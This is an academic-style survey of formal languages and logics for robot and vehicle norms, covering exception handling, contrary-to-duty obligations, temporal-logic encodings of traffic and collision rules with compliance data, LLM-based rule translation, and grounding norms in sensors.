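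The better reading depends on the rule. The last-match reading suits the drone's rule because its designers think a fire outweighs the other concerns. It works less well for one of the rehabilitation robot's rules. The robot delivers the planned meal, unless the patient wants something outside the diet, in which case it explains the diet and delivers the planned meal anyway, unless the patient's training results allow other food or the patient is very distressed, in which case it brings an approved alternative. Under the last-match reading, a distressed patient who is happy with the planned meal would get the alternative.

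Another mealtime rule from the same robot has the opposite problem. If the patient isn't ready to eat, the robot gives a reminder. If the patient is asleep, it wakes them gently. If they are in REM sleep, it leaves them alone and informs a nurse. Under the last exception, it alerts the nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). But the code reaches that exception only if all the earlier ones are true. A patient who is awake and at risk therefore gets a reminder to eat, whereas under the last-match reading the robot would alert a nurse. The nested order can also be deliberate. In the exercise rule, De Sanctis and colleagues put the check for physical problems after the encouragement step so that the robot would not interrupt sessions unnecessarily.

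Anyone who moves rules between the two systems therefore has to do more than change the keywords. A team could check the hypoglycaemia rule with the York tools, find that every patient at risk gets a nurse, and then install it in an enforcer where some don't. There is a mechanical fix in each direction:

- To keep the nested meaning in the York language, join each exception to all the earlier ones with "and". Rule4's last line becomes `unless personNearby and temperature > 35`. Curly brackets around `GoHome` and its exception do the same job.
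- To keep the last-match meaning in the nested system, join each exception to all the later ones with "or". Rule4's first exception becomes `personNearby or temperature > 35`, and its last one stays as it is.

No change is needed if each exception can be true only when the one before it is true. For example, a person can be in REM sleep only if they are asleep.

### When the robot has already broken a rule

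When an exception to a rule applies, a robot that departs from the rule has done nothing wrong. A contrary-to-duty obligation, such as a duty to apologise, arises only because somebody has broken another duty. Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2026) argue in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* that no system can prevent every violation by design, because people interpret the same law differently, legal norms can conflict, and some duties depend on what users choose to do. Software therefore has to be able to register violations and respond to them.

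The best-known system of deontic logic can't do this. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, set out its principles. Standard deontic logic adds the operator O to classical logic, with two axioms and a rule:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its first part is obligatory, so is its second part.
- D: Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
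- Necessitation: if p is a theorem of the logic, then Op is too.

We can picture this by imagining the ideal worlds, where everyone does what they should. Op is true if p holds in all of them. D guarantees that at least one exists.

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle in 1963 that this logic can't handle. Here is a version for a robot. It must not enter the bedroom at night. If it does not enter, it must not announce itself, since that would wake people for no reason. If it does enter, it must announce itself. It has entered. Write *e* for "the robot enters" and *a* for "the robot announces itself":

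1. O¬e (it must not enter)
2. O(¬e → ¬a) (it ought to be that if it does not enter, it does not announce itself)
3. e → Oa (if it enters, it must announce itself)
4. e (it has entered)
5. O¬a, from 1 and 2 by K
6. Oa, from 3 and 4
7. ¬O¬a, from 6 by D, which contradicts 5

A person would see nothing wrong with the four instructions and would know what to do next. In standard deontic logic, however, the instructions produce contradictory duties, and contradictory duties make everything obligatory. The robot would be obliged to announce itself and to keep silent, and also to do unrelated things such as flooding the kitchen.

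Lines 2 and 3 have different forms, and writing them in the same form makes one of them redundant. If both use line 2's form, the third instruction becomes O(e → a). This already follows from the ban on entering, because "if *e* then anything" is true in every world where the robot stays out. The ban equally implies that the robot ought to sing if it enters. The formula also gives the robot no duty to announce itself once it is inside. If both use line 3's form, the second instruction becomes ¬e → O¬a. This avoids the contradiction and the robot announces itself, but the second instruction is now true just because the robot has entered. It would be equally true if it required the robot to sing when it stayed out.

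Another solution is to assign the duties to different times. The robot has a duty to keep silent before it enters and a duty to speak afterwards. This works here because the violation comes before the repair, but it fails when the two happen together, as in the rule "do not enter, but if you do, enter slowly". Entering slowly implies entering, and in standard deontic logic anything implied by a required act is also required. A duty to enter slowly therefore gives the robot a duty to enter, which contradicts the ban. Hatschka and colleagues discuss the same problem with a cottage that must not have a fence but, if it has one, must have a white one.

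The principle that creates this duty to enter also causes problems when nobody has broken a rule. "The robot delivers the medicine" implies "the robot delivers the medicine or throws it away". So a duty to deliver the medicine creates a duty to do one or the other, which the robot could satisfy by throwing the medicine away. Logicians call this Ross's paradox, and the original example was about posting or burning a letter. The duty to deliver still stands, but a planner given only the derived duty could choose to throw the medicine away.

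### Logics that survive a violation

One solution is to build the condition into the duty. O(p|q) means that *p* is obligatory given *q*. To see how it works, rank the robot's possible nights from best to worst:

1. It stays out and keeps silent.
2. It stays out but announces itself.
3. It enters and announces itself.
4. It enters and keeps silent.

On a common interpretation, O(p|q) is true if *p* holds in the best of the cases where *q* holds. The best case overall is the first, so the robot ought to stay out. If it stays out, it should keep silent. If it enters, only the last two cases remain, and in the better one it announces itself. So O(¬a|¬e) and O(a|e) are both true, and they don't conflict because they concern different cases.

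The robot gains a sensible instruction for a bad situation, but it can lose the information that the situation is bad. Once it enters, both remaining cases include entry, so "stay out" is no longer among the duties that apply. A call for help has a similar effect, because the robot goes in in the best of the cases with a call. The robot can't determine from the conditional duties alone whether it owes anyone an apology.

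Hatschka and colleagues stress that a contrary-to-duty obligation is not an exception. The rule "You may enter if you announce yourself" allows the robot to come in every night, as long as it speaks. Under the rule "You must not enter, but if you do, announce yourself", every visit is a violation, and speaking only makes it less bad. The fence example illustrates the same distinction, since it also has an exception that allows a cottage by the sea to have a fence.

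Defeasible deontic logic keeps exceptions and repairs apart. Its rules hold by default, and a separate ranking says which rule wins when two disagree. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo added an operator, ⊗, for repairs. The bedroom rules might be:

- r1: night ⇒ O(¬e ⊗ a)
- r2: call for help ⇒ P(e), with r2 ranked above r1

The chain in r1 requires the robot to stay out and, if it breaks that duty, to announce itself. If it enters without a call, it has broken the first duty and must still meet the second. If someone calls, r2 defeats r1, so the robot has no duty to stay out and no breach to repair. The instruction to keep silent applies only if the robot actually stays out, which removes the step that caused Chisholm's contradiction.

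Hatschka and colleagues single out this logic as the exception among deontic logics, most of which lack both defeasible rules and efficient provers. Its main drawback is that somebody has to rank the rules. If two rules conflict and neither outranks the other, neither conclusion follows, and the robot may be left without guidance.

Hatschka and colleagues themselves use answer set programming. The programmer describes what an acceptable solution looks like, and a solver searches for solutions, called answer sets. Some conditions are strict. Others, called weak constraints, can fail at a price, and the solver looks for the cheapest answer set. In their style of encoding, the bedroom rules look like this:

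```
:~ -F(enter), not Call.                  [1:2]
:~ -Do(enter), -F(announce).             [1:2]
:~ Do(enter), -O(announce), not Call.    [1:2]
```

Each line assigns a penalty to a combination of statements. F means forbidden, O means obligatory, Do means performed, and a minus sign means that the statement is false. The first line penalises any answer in which entry is not forbidden and nobody has called for help. The label `[1:2]` sets a penalty of 1 at level 2, and the solver minimises penalties at higher levels before lower ones.

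Suppose the robot has entered and nobody has called. A strict condition in the method's common core excludes any answer in which the robot performs a forbidden act. Entry therefore can't count as forbidden, and every remaining answer incurs the first line's penalty. The solver can still avoid the third line's penalty by making the announcement obligatory. This adds a penalty of 1 at level 1, because the core slightly penalizes every duty to stop the solver from adding unnecessary ones. That penalty counts for less than another one at level 2, so the robot announces itself.

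The method gives the right action without a contradiction, and programmers can run it on existing solvers. But it represents the broken ban only as a penalty. No answer contains both "entry is forbidden" and "the robot entered", so a robot that needs to report its violations has to work them out from the penalty or keep a separate record.

The `not Call` in the third line is also a choice. It makes the announcement a repair, which the robot owes only after a wrongful entry. Without it, the robot has to announce itself after every night-time entry, even when someone has called for help. Hatschka and colleagues take the first approach in their fence example, where a fence by the sea can be any colour. A family might well want the second, since a robot that silently approaches a bed is alarming even when someone has called it.

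So far, the evidence for this method comes from worked puzzles and a version of the video game Pac-Man with added "ethical" rules, where the encoding filters a trained player's moves. Hatschka and colleagues report ethically preferable behaviour and scores comparable to earlier work, but no tests on a physical robot.

### How far "otherwise" repairs a breach

The York language has a simpler device, the word `otherwise`. In Rule2_a, the drone must sound its alarm within two seconds; `otherwise` it must go home. This looks like a contrary-to-duty obligation, because the second duty begins when the drone fails to meet the first.

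Feng and colleagues define exactly when a robot violates a rule. It breaks a requirement to act at the deadline if it has not yet acted, and it breaks a ban the first time it does the forbidden thing while the ban is in force. A rule with a fallback is satisfied if the robot meets the first duty, or if it breaks the first duty and then meets the fallback. So a drone that must sound its alarm, or fly home if it fails to, still complies with the rule if it never sounds the alarm but always flies home.

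This is reasonable for a drone with a broken loudspeaker. But a drone whose planner prefers flying home can let the two seconds run out, and the rule treats it the same way. The rehabilitation robot has five minutes to wake a sleeping patient gently for a meal, or else it must alert a nurse. If it never tries, it still follows the rule as long as it alerts the nurse, who ends up doing the robot's job. `otherwise` is therefore better for giving a robot an alternative than for making it remedy a broken duty.

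It also can't follow a ban. The grammar allows a fallback only after a requirement to act, so nobody can use it to write "stay out of the bedroom, otherwise announce yourself". A writer can add a separate rule:

```
when EnterBedroom and isNight
then AnnounceSelf within 5 seconds
```

This gets the robot to speak, and Chisholm's contradiction doesn't arise because the trigger is an event that has already happened. But the rule treats a wrongful entry the same as one in answer to a call. And since a record of the robot's behaviour has to satisfy every rule, a robot that enters wrongly fails the check whether it announces itself or stays silent. This is reasonable when engineers are checking a design, because any forbidden entry is a fault to fix. It is less useful when they are comparing two robots already in service and one handles its mistakes much better.

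### Duties owed to someone

If the robot does owe an announcement or an apology, none of these methods records who is entitled to it. eFLINT, a language that van Binsbergen and colleagues developed for laws, regulations and contracts, includes this. Each duty has a holder, who must fulfil it, and a claimant, to whom the holder owes it. In their example of an auction, the winning bidder owes payment to the auctioneer and violates the duty by delaying too long. For the robot, a duty might look like this:

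```
Duty announce-duty Holder robot Claimant resident
     Violated when stayed-silent()
```

The language also represents powers, which in the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's sense are abilities to change people's duties or permissions by doing something. The auctioneer has the power to end the bidding, which creates the duty to pay. A resident could have the power to let the robot in for one night, or to release it from a duty to apologize. Programmers could give a visiting plumber a power over the robot's camera that the homeowner can't exercise for him.

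eFLINT handles the bedroom puzzle by separating what an agent may do from what it can do. An agent that performs a forbidden action commits a violation, but the action still has its effects. Suppose entering the bedroom creates the duty to announce, and is allowed at night only after a call for help. A robot that enters without a call then has both a recorded violation and a new duty towards the resident. If the duty should follow only some entries, the programmer can add a condition with `When`.

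The language also distinguishes physical actions from institutional ones, which get their meaning from the rules. In the auction, raising a hand is a physical action that counts as placing a bid. Similarly, rolling over the threshold could count as entering the bedroom. This distinction suits robots, which may be physically able to go where they are not allowed. A condition on the physical action describes what the robot is able to do, and a condition on the institutional action describes what it is allowed to do.

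eFLINT has no built-in clock, so in the auction somebody has to declare that there has been "undue delay". A four-minute limit on an emergency call takes one word and a number in the York language, but would need a separate timer in eFLINT. Van Binsbergen and colleagues also say eFLINT is for software experts and unsuitable for legal experts, whereas lawyers helped design the York language.

Programmers also have to choose between two versions. The main interpreter supports physical actions, which a robot would need most, but draws wrong conclusions from some rules that contain "not". A newer version, which translates eFLINT into answer set programming, fixes this and usually runs faster. Programmers can also use it to search for cases in which every action was permitted but somebody still violated a duty, such as when a care robot does nothing forbidden but misses its deadline for calling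 an ambulance. However, the newer version doesn't support physical actions yet.

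## Writing traffic law as formulas over movement

Every rule in the York language begins with an event, such as an alarm or a fall. This doesn't suit a rule like "keep a safe distance from the car in front", which applies at every moment of a drive and requires a different distance at every speed. An engineer could define an event called `GapTooSmall`, but the hard part of the rule, deciding when the gap is too small, would then be in the code that triggers the event, which the York tools can't examine. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* that a car's software works with position, speed and acceleration, while traffic law relies on vague concepts such as "maintaining safe distance".

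Researchers who formalise traffic law write it as formulas about measured quantities and how they change over time. They often start with a small part of the law, such as motorway driving, because encoding a whole traffic code is hard work, as Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) note in a survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*.

### Time bounds and robustness

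Linear temporal logic has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) applied it to dual carriageways. It can express that a car must stop before it crosses a line, but not that the car must stand there for three seconds. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time bounds. If I is an interval such as [0, 3], in seconds from now, then:

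- G<sub>I</sub> φ ("always") means that φ is true at every moment in I.
- F<sub>I</sub> φ ("eventually") means that φ is true at one or more moments in I.
- φ U<sub>I</sub> ψ ("until") means that ψ becomes true at some moment in I, and φ is true at every moment before that.

Without an interval, the operator covers everything up to the end of the recording. Two more operators refer to the past. O<sub>I</sub> φ ("once") means that φ was true at some moment in the past interval I. φ S ψ ("since") means that ψ was true at some point and φ has been true ever since.

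In the MTL work on traffic described below, software first decides whether each basic statement is true, and the formula combines the answers. Signal temporal logic (STL) builds its basic statements from inequalities instead, such as "gap − 20 ≥ 0". This makes it possible to calculate how far a movement is from breaking a rule. That number is the robustness, ρ. It is positive if the movement satisfies the formula and negative if the movement violates it. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, set out the standard definition:

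- For an inequality p ≥ 0, ρ is the value of p.
- For ¬φ, it is −ρ(φ).
- For φ ∧ ψ, it is the smaller of the two values. For φ ∨ ψ, it is the larger.
- For G<sub>I</sub> φ, it is the smallest value of ρ(φ) in the interval. For F<sub>I</sub> φ, it is the largest.
- For φ U<sub>I</sub> ψ, take each moment in I and find the smaller of two numbers: ψ's robustness at that moment and φ's lowest robustness before it. The result is the largest number found this way.

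Some driving rules can be written without distances. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) divides the motorway into a grid and adds the operators Front, Back, Left and Right, so that a formula can state that another car is never in the cell directly ahead. This is meant for high-level choices, such as which lane to take, while a rule requiring a safe gap that grows with speed needs numbers.

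### A safe distance, from statute to metres

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, turned German motorway law into formulas in metric temporal logic (MTL). They collected the relevant statutes and court decisions, restated each rule in precise ordinary language that lawyers could check, defined the predicates it needed, and combined those predicates into formulas.

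For the safe distance, they cite section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations (the StVO) and article 13(5) of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. In their restatement, a car must stay far enough behind the vehicles in its lane to avoid hitting them even if they suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too small, the car must restore it within a set time, which they put at three seconds from the start of the cut-in. With shortened names, the formula is:

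```
G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,3](cut_in_starts)
   ⇒ keeps_safe_distance )
```

The cut-in clause is a defeater, written as a negated condition, as in the translation of "unless" by Troquard and colleagues. The formula requires nothing for three seconds after a cut-in starts, so a driver could speed up towards the car that cut in without breaking this particular rule. If the other car takes four seconds to change lanes, the driver behind must restore the gap before the lane change is over.

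The predicate `keeps_safe_distance` needs a number. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate b covers v²/2b before it stops. The follower also covers some distance during its reaction time t. The gap has to make up the difference between the two stopping distances. With f for the follower and l for the leader:

d<sub>safe</sub> = v<sub>f</sub>t + v<sub>f</sub>²/2b<sub>f</sub> − v<sub>l</sub>²/2b<sub>l</sub>

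Maierhofer and colleagues use a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking rates of 10 m/s² for the follower and 10.5 m/s² for the leader. If the follower drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the leader at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the required gap is 9 + 45 − 29.8, or about 24.2 metres. If both drive at 30 m/s, it is 11.1 metres. The 0.3-second reaction time suits a computer, but a person who needs a full second would have to add 21 metres to both gaps.

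In a short example drive, the leader brakes gently for two seconds and the follower reacts late. Robustness here is the actual gap minus the required gap.

| Time (s) | Follower (m/s) | Leader (m/s) | Gap (m) | Required (m) | Robustness (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 11.1 | +8.9 |
| 1 | 30 | 28 | 19 | 16.7 | +2.3 |
| 2 | 30 | 26 | 16 | 21.8 | −5.8 |
| 3 | 26 | 26 | 14 | 9.4 | +4.6 |
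| 4 | 24 | 26 | 15 | 3.8 | +11.2 |

The gap is smallest at three seconds, but by then the follower has slowed and complies again. The formula "always keep the safe distance" takes the lowest value in the last column, so the follower violates it by 5.8 metres. A more lenient rule, G F<sub>[0,1]</sub>(gap ≥ d<sub>safe</sub>), might require only that any shortfall end within a second. At each moment, F takes the higher of the current value and the next one, and G takes the lowest of the results. The same drive satisfies this rule by 2.3 metres. If the leader had started cutting in at time 0, the exemption would also excuse the shortfall at two seconds.

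Standard robustness depends only on the worst moment. A driver who comes 5.8 metres too close for a tenth of a second gets the same score as one who stays that close for a minute. Halder and colleagues propose a measure that combines the size of a violation with its duration. Units are also a problem, because a formula may compare a distance with a speed, and the smaller of 3 metres and 2 metres per second is meaningless. *Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026), which applies STL to ships, divides distances by a vessel's top speed and speeds by its maximum acceleration, so that both are in seconds.

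### How often drivers break the formal rules

Maierhofer and colleagues published nine formulas for motorway traffic rules and checked eight of them on more than 2,500 vehicles, mainly from drone recordings of German motorways. Each recording lasts several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 94.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
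| Do not impede traffic by driving too slowly | 99.8% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not pass on the right | 99.2% |
| Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 100% |
| Leave an emergency lane in a traffic jam | 100% |
| All eight | 36.6% |

The ninth rule, on making room for vehicles joining from an access ramp, did not apply because the recordings contained no ramps. The three perfect scores mean little, since nobody in the recordings stopped, turned round or got caught in a jam. The score for safe distance is worse than it looks because the formula assumes a reaction time of only 0.3 seconds. More than a third of drivers therefore followed more closely than would be safe even for a computer.

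So a car that obeys all these formulas will drive differently from most of the people around it. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that this need not slow traffic, because an automated car reacts faster than a person and can safely keep a shorter gap.

The same group later formalised five rules for junctions, on stop signs, traffic lights, giving way to the right, priority roads and left turns. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, tested them on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users, but left out pedestrians and cyclists. Their stop-sign rule is, in shortened form:

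```
G( passes_stop_line ∧ at_stop_sign ∧ ¬traffic_light
   ⇒ O( G[0,3](line_ahead ∧ standing_still) ) )
```

Before a car crosses the stop line, it must have stood still for three seconds less than a metre from the line. A car counts as still at speeds up to 0.1 m/s, to allow for measurement error. A driver who stops for two seconds breaks the rule, and so does one who waits ten seconds two metres short of the line and then rolls across.

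About 90% of the vehicles at two real junctions satisfied the stop-sign formula, but most of them never passed the stop sign, and the formula is automatically true for those. The rate among drivers who did face the sign must have been much lower. Offenders rolled through slowly, or stopped on the line or just beyond it. In simulated traffic, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late, but those figures describe the simulator, not human drivers.

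The stop-sign formula has a loophole on drives with more than one stop sign. "Once" has no time limit here, so a proper stop at the first sign would also satisfy the formula at every later one. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each scenario contains only one junction, and suggest that a real car could update the scenario as it drives.

### Collision rules at sea

Ships follow the 1972 Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGS), and a code adopted in 2026 requires autonomous ships to follow it too. *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2021) gives six MTL formulas for encounters between two engine-powered vessels on the open sea in good visibility. They cover safe distance, safe speed, crossing, head-on meetings, overtaking, and the duty of the "stand-on" vessel to hold its course while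 the other gives way.

The crossing rule puts numbers on the whole sequence. If another ship approaches from the right on a collision course and the situation lasts for 60 seconds, the ship must turn right by at least 20 degrees within two minutes of the start, and the risk must be over within three. The stand-on rule uses "until":

```
G( stand_on ⇒ ( no_turning U ¬stand_on ) )
```

Under the standard definition of "until", the formula is satisfied only if the encounter ends, so a ship that held its course would still violate it if the recording stopped before then. The COLREGS also require a stand-on vessel to keep its speed. The formula checks only course, so a ship that stopped in front of the other one would not violate it.

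Krasowski and Althoff checked the formulas against radio position reports from about 1,300 vessels in three areas off the US coast, and 98% obeyed all six. They had expected a high rate because ships on the open sea have plenty of room. The safe-speed formula is also easy to satisfy, since it accepts any speed from zero to 20 m/s, a typical engine limit. Compliance may be worse where collisions are more likely. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites an analysis of 513 collisions in which COLREGS violations were the largest contributing factor.

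The formulas leave out what a stand-on vessel should do at the last minute if the other ship fails to give way, because Krasowski and Althoff found the convention too vague on this point. Encounters with three ships are also difficult because the rules deal with pairs of vessels. A ship can therefore have a duty to hold its course for one neighbour and to turn for another, as Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*.

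All these tests treat positions as known. Dietrich and colleagues dropped that assumption in a laboratory pool, where a model tugboat had to detect when a model drillship was approaching on a collision course. Their formula is true if an encounter is coming, so positive robustness is a reason to turn away. Ordinary STL evaluates the formula for one predicted path, while their version calculates the lowest and highest robustness over a region that should contain about 95% or more of the other vessel's possible paths. The tugboat turns as soon as the highest value is above zero.

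In waves, ordinary STL detected six of eight head-on encounters, and three of the eight ended in a collision. The interval version detected all eight, with no collisions. In crossings with waves, ordinary STL triggered a turn slightly earlier on average than the interval version (5.5 seconds against 5.6), but one of its twelve encounters ended in a collision. The tests were few and took place in a pool measuring four by seven metres. A vessel that acts on the highest value in a range will probably also make more unnecessary turns, but Dietrich and colleagues do not report how many there were.

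### Who chooses the numbers

Some thresholds come directly from the law, while others have to be chosen. The COLREGS define overtaking as an approach from within 67.5 degrees of directly astern, but they give no angle for "head-on". Krasowski and Althoff use 5 degrees to either side of the bow, while Dietrich and colleagues use 10. A fast ship that approaches from 7 degrees to the right can therefore count as crossing under the 5-degree threshold and as head-on under the 10-degree one. This affects who has to move, because both ships must turn in a head-on encounter but only one must give way in a crossing.

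German traffic law has many more terms of this kind. A car may pass slow traffic on the right at "slightly higher speed", which the motorway formulas define as less than 20 km/h faster. A vehicle is in a jam if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are moving at 10 km/h or less. Braking becomes "abrupt" at 2 m/s². Driving too slowly means driving at least 54 km/h below the permitted speed, so driving at 70 km/h in an empty 120 km/h lane does not count as impeding traffic. This threshold helps explain why 99.8% of drivers passed that test.

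Maierhofer and colleagues cite statutes and a legal commentary for these rules. For the junction rules, they also cite court decisions and advice from lawyers at the University of Würzburg. But they list the numbers as "user-defined parameters", so in practice the engineer chooses them, and a court could disagree. Manas and colleagues think it is important for legal experts to validate such thresholds so that they are legally defensible. The experts' approval would help a manufacturer explain its choice, but it would not bind a judge.

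Maierhofer and colleagues argue that the law is imprecise because courts have to decide cases without good evidence of what happened. Automated cars record their surroundings, so they can follow exact rules. This is a good argument for measuring the gap between two cars, but a weaker one for deciding how large the gap should be, because vague words also let a court consider circumstances such as worn tyres. If worn tyres reduced the follower's braking from 10 to 7 m/s², the safe gap behind a car at the same speed of 30 m/s would grow from 11 metres to 30. A formula accounts for this only if somebody has provided a variable for braking and a way to measure it.

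A term like "without undue delay" raises the same problem for time. In MTL, the writer must choose a limit T in advance and write F<sub>[0,T]</sub>, as with the three seconds after a cut-in. Some researchers use fuzzy logic, which gives a term like "safe distance" a degree of truth between 0 and 1. This represents the vagueness more faithfully, but somebody still has to choose the degree of truth at which the ship turns.

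### Checking a formula against the law

Even when lawyers and engineers agree on the numbers, the formula may not match the sentence they approved. For example, the yellow-light rule in ordinary language is that a car must not cross on yellow if it can stop before the junction without braking harder than 4 m/s². The sentence doesn't specify when the car has to be able to stop. The published formula applies the ban only while the car has been able to stop this way at every moment since the light turned yellow.

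If a car travelling at 50 km/h is 35 metres from the junction when the light turns yellow, the driver ought to stop, because the car needs only 24 metres to stop gently. If the driver carries on for a second, fewer than 24 metres remain and the car can no longer stop gently before the junction. Under the standard meaning of "since", the ban then lapses, and the car can cross on yellow without a violation. An engineer could fix this by recording whether the car was able to stop when the light first turned yellow.

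A lawyer who checked only the ordinary sentence could not have noticed this, and reading the formula might not have helped. Halder and colleagues describe temporal logic as intuitive to humans, but they also cite two user studies that question whether people can interpret STL specifications. They respond that, in engineering practice, experts write the formulas or software derives them from data. That doesn't help the lawyers, regulators and judges who may have to decide whether a formula matches the law.

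Language models can now write the formulas, which makes checking them more important. In *TR2MTL* (2024), Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke had a model translate traffic rules into MTL step by step. They reported high accuracy on a small dataset but still intended a person to review the results. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, now an old model, on translating twenty rules into Prolog, a logic programming language without temporal operators. German courts had derived all twenty rules from one road marking, the solid white line.

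Zin and colleagues compared three methods:

- With nineteen worked examples and the rules in ordinary English, the model got 12 out of 20 right.
- With nineteen examples and the rules in a simplified, more regular English, it got 11 right.
- With no examples but instructions to work in stages, it got 15 right. The model had to identify who must do what, describe the road scene, and only then write the code.

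The scene description supplies facts that the law leaves unstated, such as that the line separates opposing traffic. The best method beat the next best by only three rules, so the ranking could easily change with a larger sample. The best method also got a quarter of its translations wrong, which is far too many for a car to use them without review.

Some translators can produce only grammatical formulas, but those formulas can still be wrong. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) proves that such a translator's accuracy can't exceed the share of intended formulas it can express. If it can express 90% of them and gets 95% of those right, its accuracy is 85.5%.

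A translation is harder to judge when nobody has written a correct version to compare it with. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code into first-order logic, which has no temporal operators either. The model then translated each formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. If they weren't, a model looked for the faulty step and tried to repair it.

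A separate language model compared each rule's original English with its back-translation. Across the traffic rules and a second set on hunting and fishing, it rated rules that failed the check as having 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. Passing does not prove that a formula is right, as Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge. The yellow-light formula could easily pass, because an accurate English description of it would lead back to an equivalent formula with the same loophole. The description itself would be more useful, because a lawyer could compare it with the statute without reading any logic.

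## Connecting the words of a rule to sensors and actions

Grounding connects the words of a rule to sensor readings and to actions the robot can carry out. Every rule about the physical world depends on it. Even if a lawyer approves the wording of the yellow-light rule, the car still has to recognise a yellow light. Similarly, a drone that must warn the people it films needs a way to detect people and a sound or light that counts as a warning.

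### One set of norms, several settings

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, keep the grounding separate from the norms. They group norms into institutions, such as a football match or a sale. An institution is a tuple ⟨*Arts*, *Roles*, *Acts*, *Norms*⟩, where *Arts* (artifacts) are the things the norms mention. There are three kinds of norm:

- An obligation norm requires an action, as in must(Buyer, Pay, PayForm).
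- A modal norm says where, with what or in what order people act, for example that the buyer pays before taking the goods.
- A cardinality norm limits how many agents can hold a role, such as one goalkeeper per team.

None of this refers to a particular robot. A separate structure, the domain, describes the actual setting as a tuple ⟨*A*, *O*, *B*, *F*, *R*⟩ of agents, physical objects, behaviours, affordances (which agent can perform which behaviour with which object) and state variables, such as positions.

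In the grounding ⟨G<sub>A</sub>, G<sub>B</sub>, G<sub>O</sub>⟩, G<sub>A</sub> assigns each agent a role, G<sub>B</sub> links the institution's actions to behaviours, and G<sub>O</sub> links its artifacts to objects. The same norms can apply in different settings if the grounding changes. For example, two trees can count as goalposts when children play football in a meadow, and pushing the ball can count as kicking it for a robot without legs.

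The framework checks whether a grounding is admissible, meaning that the agents can do what their roles require. For each obligation norm r(role, act, art), every agent *a* in that role needs a behaviour *b* that counts as the action and an object *o* that counts as the artifact, with (*a*, *b*, *o*) in *F*. The number of agents in each role must also be within that role's limits. The framework also checks adherence, meaning whether what happens over time follows the norms. If a robot gives Sally cash and she gives it a battery, the exchange adheres to the norms of a sale. If she hands the cash back instead, the exchange does not adhere, because cash does not count as goods.

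Tomic and colleagues demonstrated this with a children's game in which a catcher chases a runner, who visits letters on the floor and says a word that starts with each one. At first a Turtlebot was the runner and another robot, an mbot, was the catcher, and a planner worked out movements that followed the norms. To let a child play as the runner, the researchers changed only the role grounding.

The mbot would have failed the admissibility check for the role of runner because it can't go to a letter of its choice, although it can follow another player using radio tags in the floor. A designer can find this out before the game starts. However, the check is lenient. A robot needs only one suitable object for each obligation, so a runner that could reach just one of the four letters would pass.

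A bigger limitation for robots in public is that people grounded the roles by hand. A car has to work out for itself which road users have priority over it. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that checked 20 automated driving systems on real roads with virtual traffic. The two main failures were misunderstanding right of way and violating road markings. The paper suggests that many of the systems represent other road users as physical objects, without their legal priority. Such a car may detect a cyclist but not recognize that it must give way to them.

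### Where the connection fails

Getir Yaman and colleagues note that some measures come from fairly reliable sensors, such as thermometers, while software infers others from several cues. For example, it might infer distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. The rule uses only the result, not the cues. If a user's heart is racing because they have just climbed the stairs, the dressing robot might classify them as highly distressed and open the curtains while they are undressed.

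A measure can also be accurate but stand for the wrong thing. The drone's `personNearby` is a proxy for "someone is being filmed", but a zoom lens can film a woman at a window 200 metres away, and a man behind the drone can be nearby without being filmed. The measure also depends on whether the drone *has detected* a person. If its software overlooks a bystander, `personNearby` is false and the warning rule does not apply, so the drone can film him without warning and still comply with the rule as written. A log based on the drone's own measures would show no violations.

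The robot may also lack a capability that the norm needs. Calinescu and colleagues point out, though, that a robot doesn't need a thermometer to follow a rule about temperature if it can get the reading elsewhere. Even a robot with the right sensor may get the information too late. *Look Further* (2026) describes a robot for residential buildings that detects people from further away than usual and moves aside 8 metres before it meets them. If the two approach each other at a combined 2 metres per second, the person has four seconds to see what the robot is doing. The paper reports that, in a study with 42 participants, the robot's navigation was more socially compliant with the longer range than with normal detection ranges.

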